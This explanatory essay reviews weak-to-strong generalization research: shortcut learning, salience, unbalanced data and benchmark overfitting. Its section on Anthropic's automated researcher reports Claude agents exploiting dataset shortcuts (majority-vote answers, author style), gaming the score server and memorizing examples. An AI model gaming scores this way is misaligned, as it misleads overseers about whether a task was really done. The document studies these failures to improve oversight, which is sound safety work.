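Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it was the most salient. But they didn't measure salience separately here, so the explanation is partly circular. A professor's opinion is also good evidence in most settings, and without labels, the model had no way to detect that this professor was right only half the time. Some of the drop may therefore come from relying on a source that is usually reasonable to rely on. This is still a problem for anyone who needs accurate answers, because real supervisors can also be confidently wrong.

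### When the prompt names a less salient concept

The second test used datasets whose texts already have two properties, and the prompt named the one to judge. One of them, LIAR, contains political statements labelled by factual correctness and by political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's predictions matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When it was about factual correctness, the predictions of methods without correct labels still matched the political labels better, except for ensembles of PCA probes.

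The results were similar on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from a news site. The prompt described sexually explicit comments, but most methods' predictions matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the explicitness labels. Only bootstrapped prompting avoided this. The PCA ensembles that worked on LIAR failed here, so neither remedy was reliable.

These tests are closer to ordinary benchmarks than the invented professor test is, because the competing feature was already in the text. But a reader can often tell a statement's political leaning from its wording, while checking whether it is true takes knowledge of the world. The LIAR result therefore can't show whether the model followed political leaning rather than truth because leaning was more prominent or because the model was better at judging it.

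### Unbalanced and mixed datasets

Most of the methods' earlier successes came from datasets with equal numbers of true and false examples. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. With only correct solutions, CCS and PCA did much worse than on balanced data.

The researchers had expected this. Before training a probe, both methods subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and do the same for "no", to remove the trivial difference between the two words. But if every solution is correct, every "yes" is true and every "no" is false, so the subtraction should also remove the information about truth. The same should happen when every solution is wrong, yet in that case the probes did at least as well as on balanced data. The researchers call this result surprising, and it suggests that the standard explanation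 is incomplete.

Data balance also matters in weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues tried simpler alternatives to their confidence loss that only push predictions away from 50%, and found that these worked poorly on very unbalanced data.

The last dataset mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. An ideal method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones and middling scores to the opinions. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the total spread in scores came from the math:

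$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

$G$ stands for the math scores, $P$ for the political ones, and $\mu$ for the average of each. These invented scores show how it works:

| Behavior | Math scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Half 1, half −1 | All 0 | 100% |
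| Equally confident about both | Half 1, half −1 | Half 1, half −1 | 50% |
| Separates math from politics | All near 1 | All near −1 | Near 0% |

Some methods were good at ranking correct solutions above wrong ones, with an AUC above 0.8. But no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%, even with the 70-billion-parameter model. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues' (2026) summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, explains two of the failures. Some methods had learned to distinguish math from politics, and bootstrapped prompting ended up labeling all the politically liberal answers as correct.

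The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic because math problems and political opinions look so different. This test also has the least bearing on weak-to-strong benchmarks, which usually cover one subject and have a definite answer to every question.

### Predictivity and availability

To avoid circular explanations, researchers need to measure or control salience separately from what the model learns. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) does this by distinguishing a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Availability is close to what others call salience.

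They built artificial data with two features, a core feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that did so no more often. Multiplying its signal made the shortcut more available. They then compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of a statistically optimal classifier.

Networks preferred the more available of two equally predictive features, and when the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear models. When the labels were indicated by the colors of a circle and a square in a picture, an image network also relied too heavily on the larger shape's color, even when it was the less reliable clue.

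For a simplified two-layer network, they derived a rule for which feature has more influence. It is the one with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's availability and $\mu$ rises with its predictivity $\rho$:

$$\rho = \tfrac12\Big(1 + \text{erf}\big(\mu/\sqrt2\big)\Big)$$

A weak teacher's mistakes lower the predictivity of the intended concept, so a smaller advantage in availability is enough for the student to rely on a shortcut instead. Hermann and colleagues don't discuss this implication of the rule. The next table applies the rule to a shortcut that is right on 90% of examples, assuming that the teacher's mistakes are unrelated to the shortcut and that the student represents the intended concept perfectly.

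| Labels that are correct | Labels that match the shortcut | How many times more available the shortcut must be |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 82% | 1.4 |
| 70% | 66% | 1.3 |

These figures are only illustrative. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference between the features appears only in a ninth derivative, so the rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model is also very different from training a small network from scratch.

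### Which of two perfectly correlated features wins?

An informal set of experiments from 2026 measures which concept pretrained language models tend to learn when two concepts fit the training data. In one example, all the code in the training data is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, so a model trained to separate the two groups could learn to recognize either code or Spanish. Testing on Spanish prose and English code showed that a fine-tuned model had learned the language.

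The experiments covered 37 features and 663 pairs of them, mostly with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The outcome $D$ is how strongly the model favors feature $A$ over feature $B$ on the two unseen combinations, measured in log-odds and averaged. Giving each feature a single strength $s$ predicts most of the results:

$$D(A,B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

This works like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. If language had a strength of 6 and code a strength of 1, the model would favor language by 5 in log-odds, or about 150 to 1. With strengths estimated from the other pairs, the formula correctly predicted the favored concept in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for linear probes.

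Spanish text and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest. The sycophancy result doesn't conflict with Canavan and colleagues' result, because sycophancy here meant going along with a user's false claim, which is much harder to spot than the professor's stated opinion in their test.

For probes, a feature's strength depended closely on how much it changed the model's activations on average. This average change provides an independent measure of salience, which the stress test lacked. This measure predicted fine-tuning results less well, and the rankings for probes and fine-tuned models correlated at only 0.63. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved fine-tuned models towards it but hardly affected probes.

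Some conflicting examples also helped. When the training data included one of the two missing combinations, labelled according to the weaker feature, the model handled the remaining combination correctly for 69% of pairs. This failed when the difference in strength was very large, mostly for features such as lying. A student whose teacher follows the stronger feature wouldn't get examples labelled this way.

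These findings are provisional. An AI system carried out most of the experiments, and language models wrote most of the texts. The person who designed the experiments thinks the overall account has about an 80% chance of being correct, and that at least one conclusion is probably wrong.

### Fine-tuning when the labels are correct

Formal studies also find that fine-tuned language models pick up misleading features, though not always. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, added irrelevant patterns to training data for doing math, following instructions and answering questions about documents. In one example, 90% of the correct answers about a document include an irrelevant date. A model could learn to associate dates with correct answers and start adding them to its own.

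They compared ordinary fine-tuning with two preference-learning methods, DPO and KTO, and made the patterns either rare (10%) or common (90%). Models often did worse when the patterns were common, but not always. The preference methods did relatively well on math, and ordinary fine-tuning did better on tasks with a lot of context. The outcome therefore depends on the training method and the task as well as the feature.

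*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trains a model on restaurant reviews in which every positive review mentions the ambiance and no negative review does. The model learns to predict a positive opinion whenever a review mentions ambiance, although it could have learned to recognize the opinion itself.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes such failures to the training updates, which can't separate the signal that makes a task learnable from a feature that merely accompanies it. Its method, GRASP, searches for the accompanying feature without labels and keeps the model from becoming more reliant on it during fine-tuning. On three datasets, GRASP reduced bias with less damage to task performance than earlier methods.

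### How much of this applies to weak labels?

Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training or any other method that fine-tunes the model, but they note that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to those in the unsupervised methods they tested.

Burns and colleagues' confidence loss can be rewritten as training the student towards a blend of two answers. For the largest students, the blend is eventually 25% the teacher's label and 75% the student's own rounded answer. Suppose, as in the invented example of a 70% accurate teacher, that the intended concept matches 70% of the weak labels and a shortcut matches 66%. A student that follows the concept agrees with 0.25 × 70% + 75% = 92.5% of the blended target, and one that follows the shortcut agrees with 91.5%. The concept's four-point advantage shrinks to one point. If the target consisted only of the student's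 own answers, the student could fit it perfectly by following any feature that is present in half of each batch, much as in Farquhar and colleagues' proof.

But weak labels do contain evidence, which is the main reason not to apply the stress test's results directly. If a professor is right half the time and the teacher ignores the professor, the professor's opinion would match only about half of the teacher's labels. Training on those labels would discourage the student from relying on the opinion, however salient it was. If the teacher follows the professor, the labels match the opinion, and training on them would do little to discourage the student from using it.

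Naming the intended feature helped fine-tuned models much more than probes, so a fine-tuned student might follow a clear task description better than the probes did on LIAR. But the prompting methods also failed on LIAR, so a clear description may not be enough. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a student on weak labels for the same statements, once with labels from a teacher that judges facts and once with labels from a teacher that follows political leaning.

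## What happens when methods are tuned to raise the score?

Shortcuts can also affect weak-to-strong results through the choice of training method. Researchers usually try several methods and keep those with the highest PGR. If a method scores highest because it makes the student rely more on an artifact, they keep that method. The more methods they try, the more likely they are to find one like this.

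*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen and colleagues at Anthropic, April 2026) describes a very large search of this kind by AI agents.

### Nine agents and one score

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough that a fine-tuning run took less than two hours. The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time.

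The researchers built three testbeds with yes-or-no answers. Each had an ordinary test set and an out-of-distribution one, whose examples differed systematically from the training data.

| Testbed | Training and ordinary test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: which reply is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Math: whether a solution is right | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from AIME, a competition for school students |
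| Coding: whether a program is right | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

They also tried to remove patterns that a model could exploit. They made sure memorizing the pretraining data wasn't enough to solve the tasks. In the coding data, they balanced right and wrong solutions at every difficulty level, so that a model couldn't score well by rejecting all solutions to hard problems. They took the solutions from several language models to avoid a bias towards one model's style.

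Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat testbed, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Both PGRs combine the ordinary and out-of-distribution tests. The comparison favors the agents, since they worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods.

### The shortcuts they found

On the math testbed, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. According to Anthropic, one agent ignored the teacher and told the student always to choose that answer. This works because correct solutions all end in the same answer, while wrong solutions can end in different ones. Suppose a problem comes with eight solutions, of which four end in the correct answer, 42, and the others in 12, 17, 17 and 60. The most common answer is still 42, even though half the solutions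 are wrong.

The experiment was meant to test whether weak labels can teach a student to judge solutions. Taking a vote is a sensible way to solve a math problem, but it doesn't test this, because it uses neither the labels nor the reasoning in the solutions.

On the coding testbed, the agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of these groups contained more correct solutions. They could do this because the testbed used solutions from several models, as a precaution against one model's style. The models differed in ability, so clues to which model wrote a program were also clues to whether it worked.

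Most of the usual detection methods would not detect the math pattern, because it isn't present in any single example. A partial-input baseline or a word count is applied to one solution at a time, but an agent can compare all the solutions to a problem and build the pattern into its method.

The agents also gamed the scoring in other ways, and Anthropic disqualified the entries where it detected this. None of the researchers had predicted what the agents would find.

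The researchers ran the main search on the chat testbed because it was harder to game, and kept math and coding for testing the resulting methods. The two shortcuts therefore don't explain the 0.97. The chat data could still contain an unnoticed pattern, such as a link between length and quality. Its out-of-distribution examples come from different benchmarks, which makes the test more demanding than the one for coding. But the agents received scores that included those examples, so the search could adapt to them too. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set was effectively a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods.

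### Why the out-of-distribution tests missed the shortcuts

On math and coding, methods that exploited the patterns also did well on the out-of-distribution tests. This is the study's most important result about shortcuts, because researchers often rely on such tests to detect them.

An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the link between the artifact and the label. The cow classifier that detects grass would pass a test on photographs from another country's pastures. In the coding testbed, the new problems were harder, but the solutions still came from language models that differed in ability.

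An invented example shows how accurate such a shortcut can remain even when the data are balanced by difficulty. Models X and Y each attempt 100 easy and 100 hard problems. The researchers then select equal numbers of right and wrong solutions at each difficulty level. The shortcut calls every solution by X right and every solution by Y wrong, so its accuracy is the average of the two shares in the table.

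| Problems | Solved by X | Solved by Y | Share of right solutions that are X's | Share of wrong solutions that are Y's | Accuracy of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 60 | 57% | 67% | 62% |
| Hard | 30 | 10 | 75% | 56% | 66% |

The teacher and the ceiling model both do much worse on the hard problems, but the authorship shortcut does slightly better. If the teacher scored 56% on these problems and the ceiling 76%, a student that used only authorship would have a PGR of about 0.5. Balancing the labels separately for each author would reduce the shortcut's accuracy to chance, but balancing them by difficulty doesn't help.

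The math shortcut probably survived for a similar reason. AIME problems come from a different source, but wrong solutions to them can also reach different answers while the right ones reach the same answer. Voting would fail mainly on problems where the models tend to make the same mistake.

*Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) found a similar problem in machine maintenance when it tested agents that build models for monitoring equipment. The agents fitted whatever data they received, including peculiarities of how people had collected it. Their own validation couldn't reveal the problem because it relied on the same data.

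### Chance and construction

Scoring many methods on the same test and picking the best can also inflate results, even without a shortcut. Suppose 150 methods all have a true accuracy of 65%, between a teacher at 60% and a ceiling at 80%, so each has a true PGR of 0.25. On a test of 1,000 questions, the measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 150 will score about 69% by luck, which gives a PGR of 0.45. In practice, similar methods make similar errors on the same questions, so the effect is usually smaller.

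This kind of overfitting may be less common than expected. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, note that people have reused machine-learning benchmarks for years, yet most improvements on them carry over to new test sets. They suggest that successful methods can usually be described in a few words, which leaves little room for details of one particular test set.

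They tested this with Claude-based research agents on eight datasets, including SST-2 and the HH-RLHF preference data. In one experiment, agents that learned only whether each submission had beaten the best one so far did at least as well as agents that received full scores.

Such limited feedback also makes it possible to calculate how far a score can mislead. An agent's choices can depend on the validation data only through the record of which submissions were improvements. If $N_j$ is the number of possible records up to the $j$-th improvement, $n$ the number of validation examples and $\delta_j$ the accepted risk of being wrong, the measured accuracy is within

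$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

of the true accuracy. With 5,000 examples and at most 50 submissions, the margin is 2.4 points for the first submission and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. That is reassuring for accuracy but less so for PGR, which magnifies such errors when the teacher and the ceiling are close.

The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never used. To detect this, the researchers reduced each method to a very short description and gave it to a fresh agent that had the training data but not the validation data. The false gains disappeared, and the check caught all the overfitted checkpoints while correctly clearing 91% of the others.

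But it would not catch the shortcuts in the math and coding testbeds. "Choose the most frequent answer" is a very short description, and a fresh agent could follow it successfully on new problems from the same source. Bertran and colleagues drew their training, validation and final test data from the same distribution, so their results concern overfitting to particular examples, not methods that exploit how the whole dataset was made.

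Wen and colleagues also measured how complicated the agents' methods became, but this check has the same limitation. Complexity rose with PGR at first, then levelled off while PGR kept rising. This suggests that the later gains didn't come from adding more tricks, but a simple method can still use a shortcut.

Two other studies show why methods need testing on new material. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) found that GEPA, a method for automatically improving AI agents, raised scores on one set of tasks but helped only slightly on later tasks or even lowered scores on them. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote programs to analyze recordings of Quran recitation. One group seemed far ahead on raw scores, but when the researchers told the agents that a hidden test set existed, the gap disappeared and the agents stopped memorizing examples. Such a warning can't help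 an agent avoid a shortcut that also works on the hidden test set.

### What the new methods reward

Some of the agents' methods could strengthen a shortcut even if nobody intended it. One, which reached a PGR of 0.93 on chat, begins with a CCS probe and gives more weight to training examples on which the probe and the teacher agree. It then adjusts the student without using labels, by rewarding verdicts that are confident and that stay the same when the two replies swap places:

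$$\text{reward} = \big(1 - |p - (1-p')|\big)\cdot|2p-1|$$

Here $p$ is the student's probability that the reply shown first is better, and $p'$ is that probability after the two replies are swapped. A student that always prefers the longer reply has $p = 1$ and $p' = 0$ when the longer one comes first, which gives it the highest possible reward, 1. This step therefore favors a consistent rule about length as much as a consistent judgement of quality, much like the CCS loss. The weak labels in the earlier steps may still steer the student towards quality, and nothing in the results shows that it relied on length.

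Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit patterns in the student's internal representations. If the teacher follows a salient shortcut, its wrong labels may fit those patterns just as well as its right ones, and the method would keep the wrong ones too. As a partial safeguard, the method favors weak labels with a probability near 0.11 or 0.89, on the reasoning that more confident labels may come from a shortcut.

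### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The researchers applied two of the best methods from the chat search to the math and coding testbeds. They allowed changes only to the methods' settings.

| Method | PGR on math | PGR on coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second-best on chat | 0.75 | Made matters worse |

The best method still scored twice as high on coding as the best method tuned by people. Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure to relying heavily on the answers the student gives before any training, which are much weaker for code than for math.

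The math result is good evidence that the best method works beyond one chat dataset. A student that judges one solution at a time can't count how often an answer occurs, so the voting shortcut probably doesn't explain the result. The coding result is harder to interpret, because a student could recognize an author's style from a single program. Comparing right and wrong solutions by the same author would show how much of the 0.47 remains without that stylistic clue.

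A third method estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and relies more on the strong model's own predictions in those cases. It reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat testbed. The researchers then tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which replies people found helpful. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Wen and colleagues think the strong model's preferences between the replies were too faint to correct the weak labels. They had it answer only with A or B, and suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models on which they were developed.

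Anthropic's announcement calls the method tried on Sonnet 4 the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's news report *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, which emphasizes the failed transfer, also calls it the best. But according to the technical report, this method scored 0.78, and a different one scored 0.97. The trial therefore doesn't show how the top method would have done on Sonnet 4. It also can't separate the effects of the larger model and the different data, and a shortcut in the chat testbed is only one of several possible reasons for the failure.

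### When people do the tuning

People can overfit to a benchmark too, though they test fewer methods. Burns and colleagues checked their student models against correct labels many times while developing their methods, which a real supervisor of a more capable system couldn't do. To limit overfitting, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process. They adjusted the methods' settings only on smaller models and eight of the 22 datasets.

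The confidence loss therefore reached its median PGR of nearly 80% with a student that was not used to choose the settings, and mostly on datasets that were not used to choose them either. It is unlikely, then, that the method merely suited a few test sets.

Burns and colleagues also found that using correct labels for just one decision, when to stop training, gave a PGR about 10 points higher on the language benchmarks than using weak labels. They used weak labels for this decision in their main language results, but anyone who compares methods by their PGR is also using correct labels.

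Holding out tasks gives less protection against artifacts that many benchmarks share. If an answer's wording also gives away its label in the held-out datasets, a method that makes students rely more on wording could succeed on all of them. Researchers would then see the gain on the held-out tasks but couldn't tell from those scores where it came from.

### Criticism and a follow-up

The published criticism of the 2026 study is mostly about what a high score can prove. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute cite the study as an example of agents optimizing a measure of alignment. They argue that people still have to judge whether such agents are improving the underlying property or only the measure. They consider this judgement hard to check because nobody can directly observe how a future system will behave.

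Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe the result as an improvement over a "bounded human comparison" on a task that a program can score. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review what the agents wrote. The agents managed all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both submissions. Among other faults, the agents had dismissed hypotheses based on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. But to spot an artifact, a researcher has to notice when a dataset can't support a conclusion, and a PGR score doesn't measure that skill.

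Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), changed the search to make overfitting harder. Agents trained models to avoid ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and sycophancy. There was no weak teacher, so this wasn't a replication. For each behavior, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 60%.

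For all ten behaviors, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the results did not generalize. Chen and colleagues warn that the winning scores are biased upwards because each is the best of about 150 noisy results.

The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate test, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search for ways to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best method closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. Unlike the Sonnet 4 trial, this search ran on the large model itself, so it didn't depend on a method carrying over from a small one.

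## Why are gains large on language benchmarks and smaller elsewhere?

If shortcuts inflate weak-to-strong results, they should do so most on public language benchmarks, where researchers have found many artifacts. Students did recover more of the gap on those benchmarks than on other tasks. But the tasks also differ in several other ways, and Burns and colleagues list the contrast between language benchmarks and chat preferences among their open questions.

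### Three kinds of task in 2023

Burns and colleagues tested the same family of models on language benchmarks, chess puzzles and chat preferences. In the chess task, a model reads the moves of a game up to the start of a puzzle and has to give the best next move. The teacher and the student each trained on 50,000 puzzles, and the test had 5,000 more. These are the results of ordinary training on weak labels:

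| | Language benchmarks | Chess puzzles | Chat preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Yes or no | A move | One of two replies |
| Weak label | A probability | The teacher's top choice | A probability |
| PGR | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, up to more than 0.4 when the models are close in size | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |
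| As the student grows | Rises | Falls | Stays low |

The researchers also stopped training early on the language benchmarks, at the point where the student best matched the weak labels on held-out examples, but not on chess or chat preferences. Judging by their figures, early stopping added only about 5 percentage points to PGR, so it explains little of the difference in gains.

### Later results are less tidy

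Low PGR isn't a fixed property of preference data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained models on public preference datasets. One teacher-student pair came from the Llama family (1 and 8 billion parameters) and the other from Qwen3 (1.7 and 8 billion). The table gives their results on three datasets about helpfulness, with ordinary training:

| Dataset | Models | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
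|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Llama | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 0.99 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama | 74.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 0.73 |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% | 0.32 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Qwen3 | 71.1% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 1.73 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen3 | 77.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% | −0.89 |
| HelpSteer3 | Qwen3 | 75.7% | 72.7% | 79.2% | −0.88 |

Most of these PGRs mean little because the teacher and the ceiling have such similar scores. On Anthropic Helpful, the Qwen3 models score about a quarter of a point apart. The Llama results are more informative, and all three are well above the 0.1 that Burns and colleagues usually found. But the gaps between teacher and ceiling are much smaller than in the 2023 experiments, and the Llama models had already been trained to follow instructions, which probably taught them something about what people prefer.

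Results on math also vary. Shi and colleagues' student had a PGR of only 0.07 on grade-school word problems before they filtered the labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models' answers to the same kind of problem. But in *Trust Functions*, students trained by reinforcement learning on weak labels for competition problems came close to the ceiling. So task type alone doesn't determine PGR.

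### Do shortcuts explain the pattern?

The shortcut explanation fits the language results best if large models can use patterns that small ones miss. In that case, PGR should rise with student size, and it did. Hoffmann and colleagues' results show that such patterns exist in HellaSwag and PIQA, where larger models gained much of their accuracy without seeing the question.

Chess puzzles don't have answers written by crowd workers, so this explanation predicts smaller gains there. But the puzzles may still contain regularities, because people select positions that have a strong move. Captures and checks could therefore be correct more often than in ordinary games. Burns and colleagues didn't test this.

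Preference data is harder to reconcile with the explanation, because it contains obvious potential shortcuts. On the three helpfulness datasets that Le and colleagues examined, always choosing the longer reply would be right 56% to 59% of the time. On their three harmlessness datasets, the preferred reply was longer in only 34% to 43% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter one would be right up to 66% of the time. OpenAI's private data may differ, but it would be surprising if length and style didn't help at all to predict the preferred reply there.

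The shortcut explanation can account for a high PGR if only the student uses the pattern, and for a low one if both models do. For example, a small model could plausibly learn to prefer longer replies too, which would leave the student nothing to gain. Because the explanation fits either result, researchers would have to measure which models use which patterns to test it, and nobody has done this across the three kinds of task.

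Le and colleagues provide indirect evidence that models learn things specific to the preference dataset they train on. They tested students on other datasets and compared them with strong models trained on correct labels from those datasets. The students were 6.4 points less accurate on average. Models trained on correct labels from the students' original dataset were still 5.2 points less accurate, so the weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 points. Shortcuts could explain part of the 5.2 points, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and in what the raters valued, and the researchers say they can't separate these causes.

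### Answers seen in pretraining

Burns and colleagues suggest that what they call pretraining leakage may also make their results too optimistic. The strong model may have seen many of the tasks in its pretraining data, at least indirectly. For example, they think it highly likely that the data included simple science questions like those in SciQ. A future system's most advanced abilities might instead come from reinforcement learning or other training that doesn't show it people doing the task, and those abilities could be harder to draw out with weak labels.

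Leakage would produce large gains on public benchmarks and small ones on private preference data, as in the table. Chess is a partial exception, because the pretraining data included games between players rated at least 1800, a strong amateur level. But those games contain the moves people played, which are not always the best ones.

Pretraining affects whether students outperform their teachers. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with copies of two models saved at different points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The teachers had about a billion parameters, and the task was to predict which replies people had found helpful or which were harmless. Students that started from early copies did not beat their teachers. Students that started from later copies did, but their accuracy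 levelled off and fluctuated as pretraining continued.

Gains also tended to be larger when a linear probe could predict the correct answers more accurately from the pretrained model's activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student accuracy. This close relationship is partly expected, because the student was also a linear classifier on frozen activations and differed from the probe mainly in learning from weak rather than correct labels.

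These results show that the student needs what it learned in pretraining, but they don't show what that was. It could be a general sense of what makes a reply helpful, memories of similar examples, or the ability to recognize a superficial feature. Leakage and shortcuts are hard to tell apart on an ordinary test, because both can let a model score higher than it would on the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

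### Knowledge that is easy to draw out

Perhaps the students need very little supervision because a simple prompt is enough to get the right answers from them. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven of the language tasks: CosmosQA, QuAIL, SciQ, Social IQa and three of the ETHICS subsets. They compared fine-tuning with prompts containing either zero or five solved examples. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models, prompting with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

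They then put the teacher's labels on the five examples. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels, but the largest students still did at least as well as students fine-tuned on thousands of weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss was generally better than either.

This is some evidence against one version of the shortcut explanation. Five examples are far too few to reveal that a word like "never" goes with a particular label in one dataset, so a prompted student that does well is unlikely to have learned such a pattern from the weak labels. It could still use clues that require no training, such as an answer that sounds implausible regardless of the question.

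*Trust Functions* lets readers estimate how much of the measured gain exists before any weak-to-strong training. Its general-knowledge results are averages over five benchmarks, including OpenBookQA, SciQ and Social IQa. The PGRs below are calculated from the reported accuracies. In the "before" column, the untrained large model's accuracy replaces the student's.

| Task | Teacher | Student before training | Student after | Ceiling | PGR before | PGR after |
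|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo 2 (1B to 13B) | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3 (0.6B to 14B) | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Competition math, Qwen3 (1.7B to 8B) | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 27.4% | 0.63 | 0.94 |

The OLMo student's PGR of 0.83 is misleadingly high, because training on weak labels improved its accuracy by less than one point. The paper avoids this problem by measuring progress from the untrained student instead of from the teacher. By that measure, the OLMo student recovered 12% of the possible improvement, and the largest Qwen3 student recovered 87%.

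The teachers in this table were not trained on the task, unlike those in the 2023 experiments. This raises PGR, but correcting for it makes only a modest difference. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 61.9% on general knowledge after training on correct labels. If the teacher had that accuracy, the untrained 14B model would still have a PGR of 0.70.

The math results also suggest that the labels mattered less than one might think. The researchers trained the 8B model on labels from three teachers, which scored 4.3%, 10.9% and 18.9% on the test. The students scored 26.0%, 27.2% and 26.8%. The last teacher was the same 8B model before training, so a model taught by itself did about as well as one taught by a much weaker model. (The teachers' labels for the training problems may have been more accurate than their test scores.)

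Chess is the main difficulty for this explanation. The strong models' knowledge was easy to draw out, since they could already solve many puzzles without fine-tuning just by continuing the game, and larger models did better. Yet training on labels from much weaker teachers made some large students worse than they were before fine-tuning.

### Noisy preference labels

People often disagree about which chatbot reply is better, so it is tempting to blame the low PGR for preferences on noisy labels. But random noise in the test labels leaves PGR unchanged on average. If a model's true accuracy is $a$ and a share $r$ of the test labels are flipped at random, its measured accuracy is

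$$a' = r + (1-2r)\,a$$

Suppose the teacher, student and ceiling have true accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90% on a binary task, and a quarter of the test labels are flipped at random. Their measured accuracies will be 55%, 62.5% and 70%. The gaps are half as large, but PGR is still 0.5. Random label noise therefore makes PGR less precise but doesn't lower it.

Noise in the training data has less predictable effects, because it can harm both the teacher and the ceiling. If raters instead have a systematic bias, such as rewarding length, the models will learn to predict it, and a student that judges the content better will score lower as a result.

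Burns and colleagues also raised PGR on preferences to between 0.3 and 0.4, comparable to the results on the other tasks, without training on cleaner labels. They first trained the models on the text of the conversations, then stopped the later training at the best point. Choosing that point required correct labels, but the result suggests that noise alone doesn't keep PGR at 0.1.

### The distance between the models

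A teacher that is far weaker than its student might provide too little guidance, and this seems to be true on chess. Burns and colleagues trained a chain of models, each learning from the next smaller one. With two intermediate models between the teacher and the final student, PGR improved, especially for the largest students. Accuracy also kept rising with student size instead of levelling off.

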